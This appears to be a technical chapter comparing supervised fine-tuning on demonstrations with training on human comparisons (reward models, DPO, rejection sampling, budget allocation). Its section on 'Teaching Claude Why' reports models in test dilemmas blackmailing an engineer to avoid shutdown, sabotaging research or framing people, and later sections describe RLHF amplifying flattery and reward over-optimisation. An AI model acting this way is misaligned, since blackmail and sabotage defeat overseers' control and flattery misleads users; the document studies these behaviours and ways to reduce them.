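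"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" gives several reasons why a model can learn more from comparisons between answers than from copying them. Even skilled labellers write very differently from one another, and a model that copies their answers learns this whole range, including the worst work. It is also limited by how well the best labellers write. Labellers probably differ less when they compare two answers, so a reward model soon learns to give the worst ones low scores. In Meta's results, low-scoring answers gradually disappeared as training moved from SFT through successive rounds of RLHF. The model also sometimes writes in ways that none of the labellers would have thought of, but they can still judge the result, much as people who cannot paint can criticise a painting.

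The evidence for this account is limited. Meta published no scores from the 180-example check, which showed that the model often matched the labellers, but not that it surpassed them. Low-scoring answers also disappeared, but this is expected when a model is trained to raise its reward-model score, whether or not people like the new answers better. The researchers hypothesise that RLHF is the main source of superior writing in language models.

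Stronger evidence comes from *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), in which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using the posters' own summaries as demonstrations. They then collected human comparisons of summaries and used them for RL. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with comparisons to the posters' summaries 61% of the time. A model ten times as large, trained only on the demonstrations, came close to the posters' level but won only 43% of the time.

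The Reddit users set a fairly low standard, since they were summarizing their own posts for other users and nobody was paying them to be careful. The models' summaries were also longer, which readers tended to like. After the researchers adjusted for length, people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with comparisons over the Reddit users' own about 65% of the time.

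#### How judging gets past the limit

In the ten-labeller example, a model that has copied the labellers gives an excellent answer 30% of the time. If it writes four answers and a reliable judge picks the best, the chance that at least one is excellent is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. With ten answers it is 97%. Similarly, when Touvron and colleagues used a reward model to score up to 100 answers to each prompt, the best score kept rising as they sampled more answers, while the median stayed the same. They then fine-tuned the model on the best answers, which is SFT on examples that a judge has selected.

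Selection alone can only make the labellers' best work more common. To do better than any labeller, the model has to write something new. Suppose half the labellers explain things clearly but choose confusing examples, and the other half do the reverse. A model that learned the two parts separately and combined them at random would pair a clear explanation with a good example a quarter of the time, which no labeller had done. A judge can then pick out those answers for further training.

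A model trained to copy labellers' answers can sometimes be more accurate than the labellers, even without a judge to compare the answers. If each labeller gets a fact right 80% of the time and their mistakes all differ, the correct version will be by far the most common in the data. A model that always chooses the likeliest version would then be right more often than a typical labeller. The labellers' accuracy is therefore not a strict upper limit, at least for scattered errors of fact. Choosing the likeliest version does not help when most labellers share a mistake, or when only a few of them can write well.

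The limit has also risen since 2023, because developers can now hire specialists or have a stronger model write the demonstrations. A small model trained on a stronger model's answers can improve a great deal before the stronger model's ability limits it. A developer building the strongest model available has no stronger model to copy and reaches the limit sooner.

### When judging is easier than writing

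The argument for comparisons depends on judging an answer being easier than writing one, which varies with the task. Most readers can check a summary against the original text. Choosing between two diagnoses may take as much medical knowledge as making one, and a judge without that knowledge may fall back on style. This happened with the crowd workers who rated imitations of ChatGPT highly and with the automatic judge that preferred well-presented but wrong solutions to maths problems.

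Judging answers also gets harder as they get closer in quality. Meta's labellers recorded how much better their chosen answer was, and the researchers tested how often the helpfulness reward model scored that answer higher.

| Labeller's rating of the chosen answer | Reward model agreed |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |

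Guessing would give 50%, so the reward model had learned almost nothing useful about the closest pairs. Labellers also agreed less with one another on these pairs. Comparisons are therefore good for separating misleading answers from excellent ones, but much less useful for deciding which of two excellent answers is better.

#### A puzzle about reward models

Swamy and colleagues studied when the difference between judging and writing makes RL worthwhile. They compared two ways of using the same human comparisons. Offline training adjusts the writing model directly on the fixed set of comparisons. Online training uses the comparisons to build a reward model, which then ranks new answers from the writing model.

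In theory, the extra steps should not help. The reward model is trained only on the comparisons, so its rankings cannot contain any new human judgement. The researchers prove that if training works perfectly and the two models can represent the same preferences, both methods produce the same final model.

In practice, the two routes gave different results. The researchers trained models from the Pythia family to summarise Reddit posts, using the data that Stiennon's team had collected. Both routes used the same starting model, comparisons and training method (DPO). In the online route, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. GPT-4o, used as the judge, chose the online model's summaries more often, by 10 to 12 percentage points. The gap stayed about the same when the researchers used smaller parts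 of the dataset.

The online version's advantage did not come from more training, because both versions took the same number of steps. It did not come simply from having more examples either, because nearly tripling the number of posts made almost no difference to the online version. Online training improved on an offline model even when all the comparisons came from a single model's summaries, so the reward model did not need an unusually varied set of examples.

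The researchers' explanation is that a reward model has an easier task to learn. They give the example of a maze, where checking a route only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without passing through a wall, while finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A limited set of examples may be enough to teach a model to check routes but not to find them. Once the reward model has learned a fairly simple rule, online training only has to look for ways of writing that satisfy it, whereas offline training has to choose among all possible ways of writing.

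A reward model much smaller than the writing model picked the best summary about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better, so judging these summaries evidently did not require a large model.

#### Closing the gap

If the explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage on tasks where judging an answer is as hard as writing one. The researchers created two such tasks.

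In one experiment, the model had to summarise each post in two words. Such a short answer needs hardly any planning, and once a judge can score every pair of words, the best one is in effect already known. Online training improved on offline training by about one percentage point at most.

In the other, an automatic measure called ROUGE-L scored each summary by how many words it shared, in the same order, with one human-written summary. To predict that score, a reward model would need the wording of the human summary, and with that it could write the summary itself. Online training brought no improvement, but a second round of offline training raised the score slightly, so there had been room to improve.

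Both results match the prediction, so the explanation has better support than one made up afterwards. But both tasks are artificial and differ from ordinary summarising in other ways. Two-word summaries, for example, leave less room for one model to be clearly better than another. All the experiments involved summarising, and the researchers say only that they failed to disprove their explanation. They expect online training to have a larger advantage on tasks that need long-range planning, and none with unlimited comparisons.

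These experiments test two ways of using comparisons, so they do not measure how much SFT loses by having none, but they do help a developer decide where RL is likely to be worth the extra work. RL is promising for writing long reports whose faults are easy to spot. A model that only sorts messages into categories probably has little to gain, because choosing a category and checking it are nearly the same task.

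### Values learned from demonstrations

SFT appears to shape what a model values as well as how it writes. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions that models expressed during training and found that SFT largely set them, while later training on comparisons usually changed them little.

The researchers put together 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" They used Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At many points during training, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

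SFT quickly changed the stance of the models' answers, and the direction depended on the dataset. WildChat contains real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model. After training on it, the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, the neutral share barely moved and the share of supportive answers rose by 15 points.

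The difference came from the data. Of the WildChat examples related to the questions, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the related Alpaca examples were supportive. The models had learned the balance of opinion in the demonstrations, just as the model in the ten-labeller example learned the shares of good and bad answers. These datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them views on immigration.

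#### Why comparisons changed so little

The researchers then trained the models on two widely used sets of comparisons, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. They tried three methods: PPO (the usual RL algorithm for RLHF), DPO, and SimPO (a variant of DPO). They describe the resulting changes in opinion as minimal, and most were, but some were sizeable. On climate change, training on UltraFeedback raised the share of supportive answers by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO, compared with 1 point with DPO.

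The changes were small partly because the chosen and rejected answers usually expressed similar opinions. They differed mostly in tone, length and style, so the comparisons gave little information about which opinion was better. To test this, the researchers had a larger Qwen model write a supportive and an opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained some models to prefer the supportive answers and others to prefer the opposed ones.

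With these pairs, DPO raised the smallest Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points when supportive answers were preferred. When opposed answers were preferred, it moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. SimPO raised support by 15 points. PPO barely changed the model's support in either direction, which the researchers attribute to its penalty for moving away from the SFT model. With a weaker penalty, PPO changed the model's opinions more.

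So comparisons can teach values, but only if the answers in each pair express different values and the training method lets the model's values change. A developer who relies on a standard set of comparisons may leave the model with whatever opinions the demonstrations contained. Bhatia and colleagues also cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues that reports a similar pattern for safety in Google's Gemini models, where SFT was the main influence. Bhatia and colleagues measured only the opinions that models state when asked, which may differ from how the models act.

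#### Demonstrations that give reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, aimed at stopping a model from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds private information it could use to blackmail him. In others, it has a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

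The researchers first had Claude respond to thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on the responses that avoided the misconduct. They then tried responses that also explained why the misconduct would be wrong. They generated these by adding instructions about honesty and respect for rules, which they removed before training. Finally, they used conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and Claude gives advice.

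| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct only | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice conversations were the least like the tests, since the model in them was not acting on its own and had nothing to gain. Yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. The model trained on them also did best in a broader automated check for misconduct. By contrast, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than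 the later Claude Opus 4.5.

These results are compatible with the argument that likelihood cannot rank answers. Training used the ordinary loss, but the demonstrations contained rankings in words. After training on the advice conversations, the model would typically list its options in the blackmail test, explain why threatening the engineer would be wrong, and conclude that it should accept the shutdown. A model can learn from such text that one action is better than another, and why, without training on a rejected answer. This works only for preferences that people can put into words.

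Preparing the data also took judgement. Claude compared each piece of advice with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and rewrote the advice to fit it better. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The researchers also tried selecting responses to the dilemmas with Anthropic's RLHF reward model, which was trained on comparisons to score answers. This gave worse results than a simple check for good conduct. They think the reward model had not learned what good behaviour looked like in such situations. A reward model can therefore have the same gaps as the demonstrations.

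#### Documents and stories

The researchers also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on fiction about AI systems that behave well and explain their decisions. None of this text contained demonstrations, and none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. After a short stage of ordinary SFT, the model trained on a large set of these texts resorted to blackmail in 19% of tests, compared with 65% for a model trained without them. In separate experiments with a smaller Claude model, the benefit of such documents lasted through later RL.

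Models learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers. The researchers suggest that a base model is used to picking up facts from documents, while question-and-answer examples may partly teach it to invent details about itself. The trained models still gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so they had not fully adopted the character in the documents.

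Kutasov and colleagues do not know exactly why these methods work. They ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized Claude models, and their tests cover a limited range of misconduct. They regard the methods as an addition to good RL training, not a replacement for it.

Training on good conduct alone did little, even for dilemmas like those in the training data. The wider improvement came after the researchers had tried many versions of the data and kept the ones that worked. A developer who tries to teach values through SFT should therefore expect the first attempt to work only in a narrow range of situations, and should test it in situations very different from the demonstrations.

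## Adding human comparisons: methods, gains and how to split the budget

Human comparisons show which outputs people prefer, which demonstrations don't. Developers can train a reward model on the comparisons, then use it for RL or to pick new examples for ordinary SFT. They can also train on the comparisons directly with DPO.

### Turning choices into scores

A reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues removed the layer that produces token probabilities and trained the rest to give each answer a single score, r. The difference between two scores predicts how likely a labeller is to prefer one answer to the other:

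probability of the labeller's choice = σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse)

Here "better" means the answer the labeller chose. If it scores 1.2 and the other answer scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8, so the reward model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 69% and the loss is 0.37. If the labeller had chosen the other answer, the loss would have been 1.17. Training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's, in proportion to the probability the model gave the rejected answer. Surprising choices therefore have the largest effect, just as improbable tokens do in SFT. Adding 100 to both scores would not change the loss, because it depends only on the difference.

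InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within one epoch, because each answer appeared in up to eight pairs. Processing all the pairs from one prompt in the same update prevented the overfitting.

In the RL stage, PPO works with a reward that includes a penalty:

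reward = r − β log(p / p_SFT)

Here p is the current model's probability of writing the answer, p_SFT is the SFT model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from a limited range of answers, so its scores become less reliable as the current model's writing changes. For the same reason, Meta collected comparisons of answers from its latest Llama 2 models before each new round of training.

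### Direct preference optimisation

RL with a reward model is complicated and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can pursue the same goal without either. They started from a known result about the model that would maximise the reward with the penalty:

p(y) = p_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The reference model, p_ref, is usually the SFT model, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives:

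r(y) = β log(p(y) / p_ref(y)) + β log Z

Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β log[p(better) / p_ref(better)] − β log[p(worse) / p_ref(worse)])

The first logarithm measures how much more likely the better answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the worse answer. Both are zero at the start, when the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the first increases relative to the second.

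The setting β determines how far the model must move to fit a given preference. To predict a choice with a probability of 69%, as in the earlier example, β times the gap must reach 0.8. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the ratio of the better answer's probability to the worse one's must grow about 3,000-fold. For two answers of 100 tokens each, this means raising the probability of each token in the better answer by about 4% and lowering it by a similar amount in the worse one. With β at 0.5, the ratio only has to grow about fivefold, so the model stays closer to the reference.

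DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. When Rafailov's team left this weighting out, the model could start producing degenerate text. The loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall even when both become less likely, provided the rejected one drops faster.

In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at summarising and dialogue. But DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, and in summarising experiments, Swamy and colleagues found that it helped to rank new answers as the model changed.

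### Fine-tuning on the best-scored answers

Meta used rejection-sampling fine-tuning on Llama 2. The model wrote many answers to each prompt, and Meta then ran SFT on the highest-scoring ones. Human preferences affect this training only through the choice of examples, so the distinction between SFT and RLHF is less sharp than the names suggest.

Rejection sampling differs from RL mainly in that it discards the answers it doesn't select. An RL method such as GRPO instead compares each answer's score with the average for its prompt and makes below-average answers less likely. RL also keeps sampling from the model as it changes, while rejection sampling usually collects a whole dataset before training on it.

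Meta used only rejection sampling for most of Llama 2's rounds of training on comparisons, and added PPO towards the end. The largest model wrote all the candidate answers, and Meta trained the smaller models on the selected ones, so they also learned to copy a stronger model. In the early rounds, Meta selected only from the previous version's answers, and the third version got worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then included the best answers from all earlier versions, and says this solved the problem.

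### How much comparisons improve a model

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, to those of GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt 71% of the time (±4 percentage points), and to the SFT model's 73.4% of the time (±2 points). Given these margins of error, the last two figures do not contradict the finding that the SFT model was better than prompted GPT-3. Labellers even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Labellers who had written none of the training data had similar preferences.

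RL made the model worse at some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing general text into the RL stage greatly reduced these declines, and labellers liked the answers just as much.

#### Unfamiliar requests and variety

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such gains extend to new kinds of request. The researchers trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts and also tested it on news articles. They then gave existing instruction-following models built on LLaMA 7B two unfamiliar sets of requests, one a mixture from public sources and the other made up of instructions with several steps that often built on one another. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with reference answers.

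RLHF did better than SFT on every set. On unfamiliar requests, its performance dropped clearly less than SFT's only for the instructions with several steps. On the news articles and the mixed requests, the two methods lost about the same amount. The evidence that RLHF generalises better therefore comes mainly from the instructions with several steps, which were the hardest test.

RLHF also made the summaries less varied. The researchers generated 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, and those from the RLHF model were much more alike in wording and meaning than those from the SFT model. A measure based on contradictions between summaries showed no real difference. A stronger KL penalty, which should have kept the model closer to the SFT model, reduced both quality and variety. On instruction following, the researchers saw no meaningful loss of variety, perhaps because their measures suit short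 texts better than long ones.

Kirk's team also tried leaving the SFT model unchanged and having a reward model choose the best of 16 answers. This beat RLHF at summarising but lost to it at following instructions. Selection was therefore enough for summarising without RL, but generating 16 answers for every request takes much more compute than generating one.

#### The choice of comparison data

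More recent results show how much the gain depends on the comparisons. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained each of two SFT models with DPO on five public datasets. The table shows average scores on 14 tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths, coding and instruction following.

| Comparison dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
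| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO dataset | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |

The best dataset improved Llama by 3.9 points and the worst by 0.1. With TuluDPO, Llama's instruction-following score rose from 72.5 to 80.4 and its hard maths score from 12.1 to 22.7, but its general knowledge score rose by only about one point. Code-Preference-Pairs produced a tiny average gain, but it raised one coding score from 57.9 to 70.7 and lowered a science reasoning score from 55.0 to 45.1. These tests mostly have answers that a program can mark, so they do not measure how much people liked the models' writing.

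### Splitting a fixed budget

None of these experiments shows what developers would have achieved by spending the same money on more demonstrations. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, addressed this with more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs on summarising, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school maths, using budgets of up to 20,000 examples. They spent 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of each budget on demonstrations and the rest on comparisons, which they used for DPO after SFT. At first, they assumed that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same. For each task, either people or models produced the data for both stages, so the source of the data did not distort the result.

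With fewer than 1,000 examples in total, SFT alone generally did best. As the budget grew, the best split included a larger share of comparisons. On summarising, helpfulness and maths, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did about as well as 20,000 examples, three-quarters of them demonstrations.

#### Why maths needed some demonstrations

Leaving out SFT worked badly, especially in maths. Even with 10,000 comparisons, applying DPO directly to a base model improved maths only modestly. Spending less than a tenth of the budget on demonstrations before DPO improved results by 15% to 20%.

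The researchers read 50 maths answers from each of several models to find out why. The base model often replied with a word or a phrase, even when the prompt asked for steps. After DPO alone, it wrote out some reasoning, but not in the requested format. A model trained on 1,000 demonstrations before DPO used the format and solved more problems. The reference model in the DPO loss partly explains this. If the reference almost never reasons in steps, the trained model has to move far away from it to learn to do so, which DPO discourages. Lowering β helped slightly.

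On maths, even the best split of the budget between SFT and comparisons was only modestly better than SFT alone. The study used LoRA, models with under 10 billion parameters, and mainly DPO, so it doesn't show how a full RL stage would compare. KTO, another method of learning from preferences, gave a similar pattern.

#### One budget at two prices

Suppose a developer has $10,000 and a comparison costs $1. The table shows how many demonstrations and comparisons the money buys if a demonstration costs $1 or $5.

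| Share of money for demonstrations | At $1 per demonstration | At $5 per demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 and 0 | 2,000 and 0 |
| 75% | 7,500 and 2,500 | 1,500 and 2,500 |
| 25% | 2,500 and 7,500 | 500 and 7,500 |
| 10% | 1,000 and 9,000 | 200 and 9,000 |

If a developer spends a tenth of the money on demonstrations, they make up a tenth of the examples at equal prices but only about 2% at the higher price. To keep demonstrations at a tenth of the examples, the developer would have to buy about 714 demonstrations and 6,430 comparisons, spending 36% of the money on demonstrations. A rule about shares of examples can therefore mislead a developer who applies it to spending.

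Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 for each maths demonstration written by GPT-4o and $0.0011 for each comparison, a ratio of about 2:1. For human work, they cite earlier estimates of $0.50 to $1 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison. They describe this ratio as between 2:1 and 1:1, but these prices give 1.5:1 to 0.75:1, so a simple demonstration may cost less than a comparison. Expert demonstrations can cost hundreds of times as much. In simulations with price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5, spending most of the money on demonstrations was best only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

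#### How exact the split must be

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, found that many splits work nearly as well as the best one. For most tasks, 55% to 75% of the possible range of splits came within 10% of the best score. The pattern was the same with GRPO in place of DPO. Making demonstrations two, five or ten times as expensive as comparisons generally widened the range, but spending nothing on demonstrations was consistently worse.

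Ten per cent is a wide margin, however. Doubling the data multiplied Llama-3-8B's maths accuracy by about 1.09, so losing a tenth of that accuracy is slightly worse than losing half the examples. A developer who cares about a difference of that size still has to test several splits.

Most of this testing can be done on small models. Wang's team propose training the smallest model in a family with five different splits at the full labelling budget, finding the range of splits that come within 5% or 10% of the best, and using the midpoint of that range for the larger model. In their runs with models of up to 8 billion parameters, the chosen split came within 5% of the best result on the larger model 94.3% of the time, and within 10% 97.1% of the time. They estimate that training an 8-billion-parameter model on one example costs at most about $0.0003, so most of the budget goes to human labelling.

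The trend towards comparisons may not continue indefinitely. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) examines how to split computing power rather than labelling money, using a simplified mathematical model rather than real language models. In that model, errors in the SFT data raise the best share for RL, but as the total budget grows, that share first rises and then falls.

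### Paying people or models to compare

Developers can also spend the budget on comparisons made by other models. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimated that a human comparison costs $1.30 and a synthetic one costs one or two cents. For each synthetic comparison, a small model writes a prompt and two answers, and a larger model judges them. At these prices, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones on helpfulness.

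They trained models on each set, using SFT on the preferred answers and then DPO, and an automatic judge compared the models' answers with reference answers. Synthetic data brought most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars, then the gains levelled off. Human data did little for helpfulness at up to $1,000, but at $13,000 it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summarising, human data never matched synthetic data within the budgets tested, and small amounts made Qwen-2.5-7B worse. This model won 41% of the judge's comparisons before training, 20% after training on 230 human comparisons and 53% after 12,000. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources generally gave worse results than using the better one alone.

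The automatic judge may favour the same kinds of output as the model that labelled the synthetic data, although the two came from different developers. When two of the researchers checked 50 comparisons for each task, the judge agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. But on summarising, the researchers agreed with each other only 60% of the time. The study is therefore good evidence for starting with synthetic comparisons, but weaker evidence that people would prefer the results.

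Human involvement does not guarantee good data either. One dataset inferred preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, which also reflect humour and visibility. Training on it made all three models worse, and it still gave worse results than the better human dataset after the researchers removed off-topic and low-scoring examples.

### What comparisons do not fix

#### Mistakes and differences of taste

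InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Suppose every comparison has a right choice and each labeller independently makes it with probability q. Two labellers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 72.6% when q is about 84%. The majority choice of three labellers would be right about 93% of the time, but would cost three times as much as a single labeller's choice.

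However, the same rate of agreement would appear if nobody made mistakes but 84% of labellers had one taste and 16% had the opposite. Majority voting would then remove most of the minority's choices from the data without correcting any errors. A developer cannot tell which situation applies from the agreement rate alone, so it helps to ask labellers for their reasons.

Close pairs remain uninformative even when clear pairs are easy to predict. When Meta tested Llama 2's helpfulness reward model on safety comparisons, the model predicted labellers' choices on 90% of the clearest pairs but only about 55% of the closest.

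Noise is also common in public data. Djuhera and colleagues had an independent reward model score the answers in their five datasets. In four of them, the scores matched only 70% to 80% of the recorded preferences. They selected the best examples from all five for a new dataset, UltraMix, partly by dropping pairs where the scores contradicted the recorded preference. UltraMix was 30% smaller than TuluDPO and gave better results on key tests. But a mismatch does not prove that the original label was wrong, so this kind of filtering also favours the kinds of answers that the reward model scores highly.

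#### Readers who disagree

A reward model with one score per answer treats a divided group as a single reader with a mild preference. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a detailed answer and 40% prefer a short one, and the SFT model writes each half the time. The fitted scores differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Under the formula behind DPO, the ideal model with β at 0.1 then favours the detailed answer by:

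(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β) = 1.5^10 ≈ 58 to 1

About 98% of users would get the detailed answer, including most of those who wanted a short one. SFT on demonstrations in the same proportions would have given it to 60%. So the strong selection that helps RLHF remove rare bad answers can also remove good answers that a minority prefers. Ouyang's team acknowledge that their method fits the stated preferences of a particular group, mainly their labellers and themselves, rather than human values in general.

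#### Flattery

People often like an answer that agrees with them, even when they are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training can amplify a small bias of this kind. If a reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average than correcting ones, it has learned the bias, and even light training towards high scores makes agreement more common. With stronger training, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can have the same effect, even when correcting answers score higher on average.

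Suppose the SFT model agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.2 more than every correcting one. With that gap, labellers choose the agreeing answer only 55% of the time. With β at 0.1, the ideal model multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2/0.1), or 7.4, and agrees 76% of the time. If the SFT model agreed only 1% of the time, the ideal model would agree 7% of the time. This fits the researchers' finding that the effect nearly disappears when a model is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes.

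Choosing the best of many answers has a similar effect, so rejection-sampling fine-tuning does not avoid the problem. Shapira's team measured such gaps in reward models across several models and datasets and report that the gaps changed behaviour in every configuration tested. Their remedy lowers the scores of agreeing answers just enough to stop flattery from increasing, which requires a way to detect agreement with a false claim.

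Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an extreme case of flattery in a released product. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, a user told the model that he felt he was both a god and a prophet, and it replied admiringly. Lambert notes that human comparisons can reinforce such behaviour when the people making them favour support and confidence over accuracy.

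#### Scores that rise while answers get worse

RL can keep raising the reward model's score after the answers have stopped improving. Lambert calls this over-optimisation. Unlike an overfitted model, an over-optimised one gets higher scores on new prompts, but the scores no longer reflect what users want. It might write long, confident answers that are no more helpful, or repeat rare tokens that score well.

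Lambert illustrates this with a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used one for RL and kept the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, the first reward model's scores kept rising without a matching rise in the second's. A developer can use the same check, but two reward models trained on similar comparisons may both score flattering or long answers too highly, so people still need to read some of the answers.

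Too much DPO training can also make a model worse, even though DPO has no separate reward model. When Banerjee and colleagues raised spending on synthetic helpfulness data to $1,000, the win rate of one model, Olmo-3-7B, fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Unfinished answers are easy to count, and a sharp rise is a good reason to run a full evaluation, though a steady rate does not show that further training is safe.

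### When to stop writing demonstrations

If the developer can collect fewer than about 1,000 examples in total, demonstrations are usually the better choice. With more examples, the model's own answers can help the developer choose between demonstrations and comparisons. If the answers have the right form and follow the instructions but vary in quality, the developer can sample 16 answers to each of a few hundred prompts and ask people to pick the best. When the best is clearly better than a typical answer, the model can already write what people want, and comparisons can make it do so more often. When even the best answer fails, a comparison only identifies the least bad one, and the developer then needs demonstrations of the missing skill or a better base model.

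A developer can also repeat Meta's check by having judges compare new demonstrations with the model's answers, without telling them which is which. Once the judges no longer prefer the demonstrations, adding more will mostly teach the model to write as it already does. After its check, Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons, more than 50 for each demonstration.

Before moving money to comparisons, the developer should have two labellers judge the same few hundred pairs of answers. If they agree only slightly more than half the time, the comparisons will be mostly noise until the guidelines are clearer or the answers in each pair differ more.
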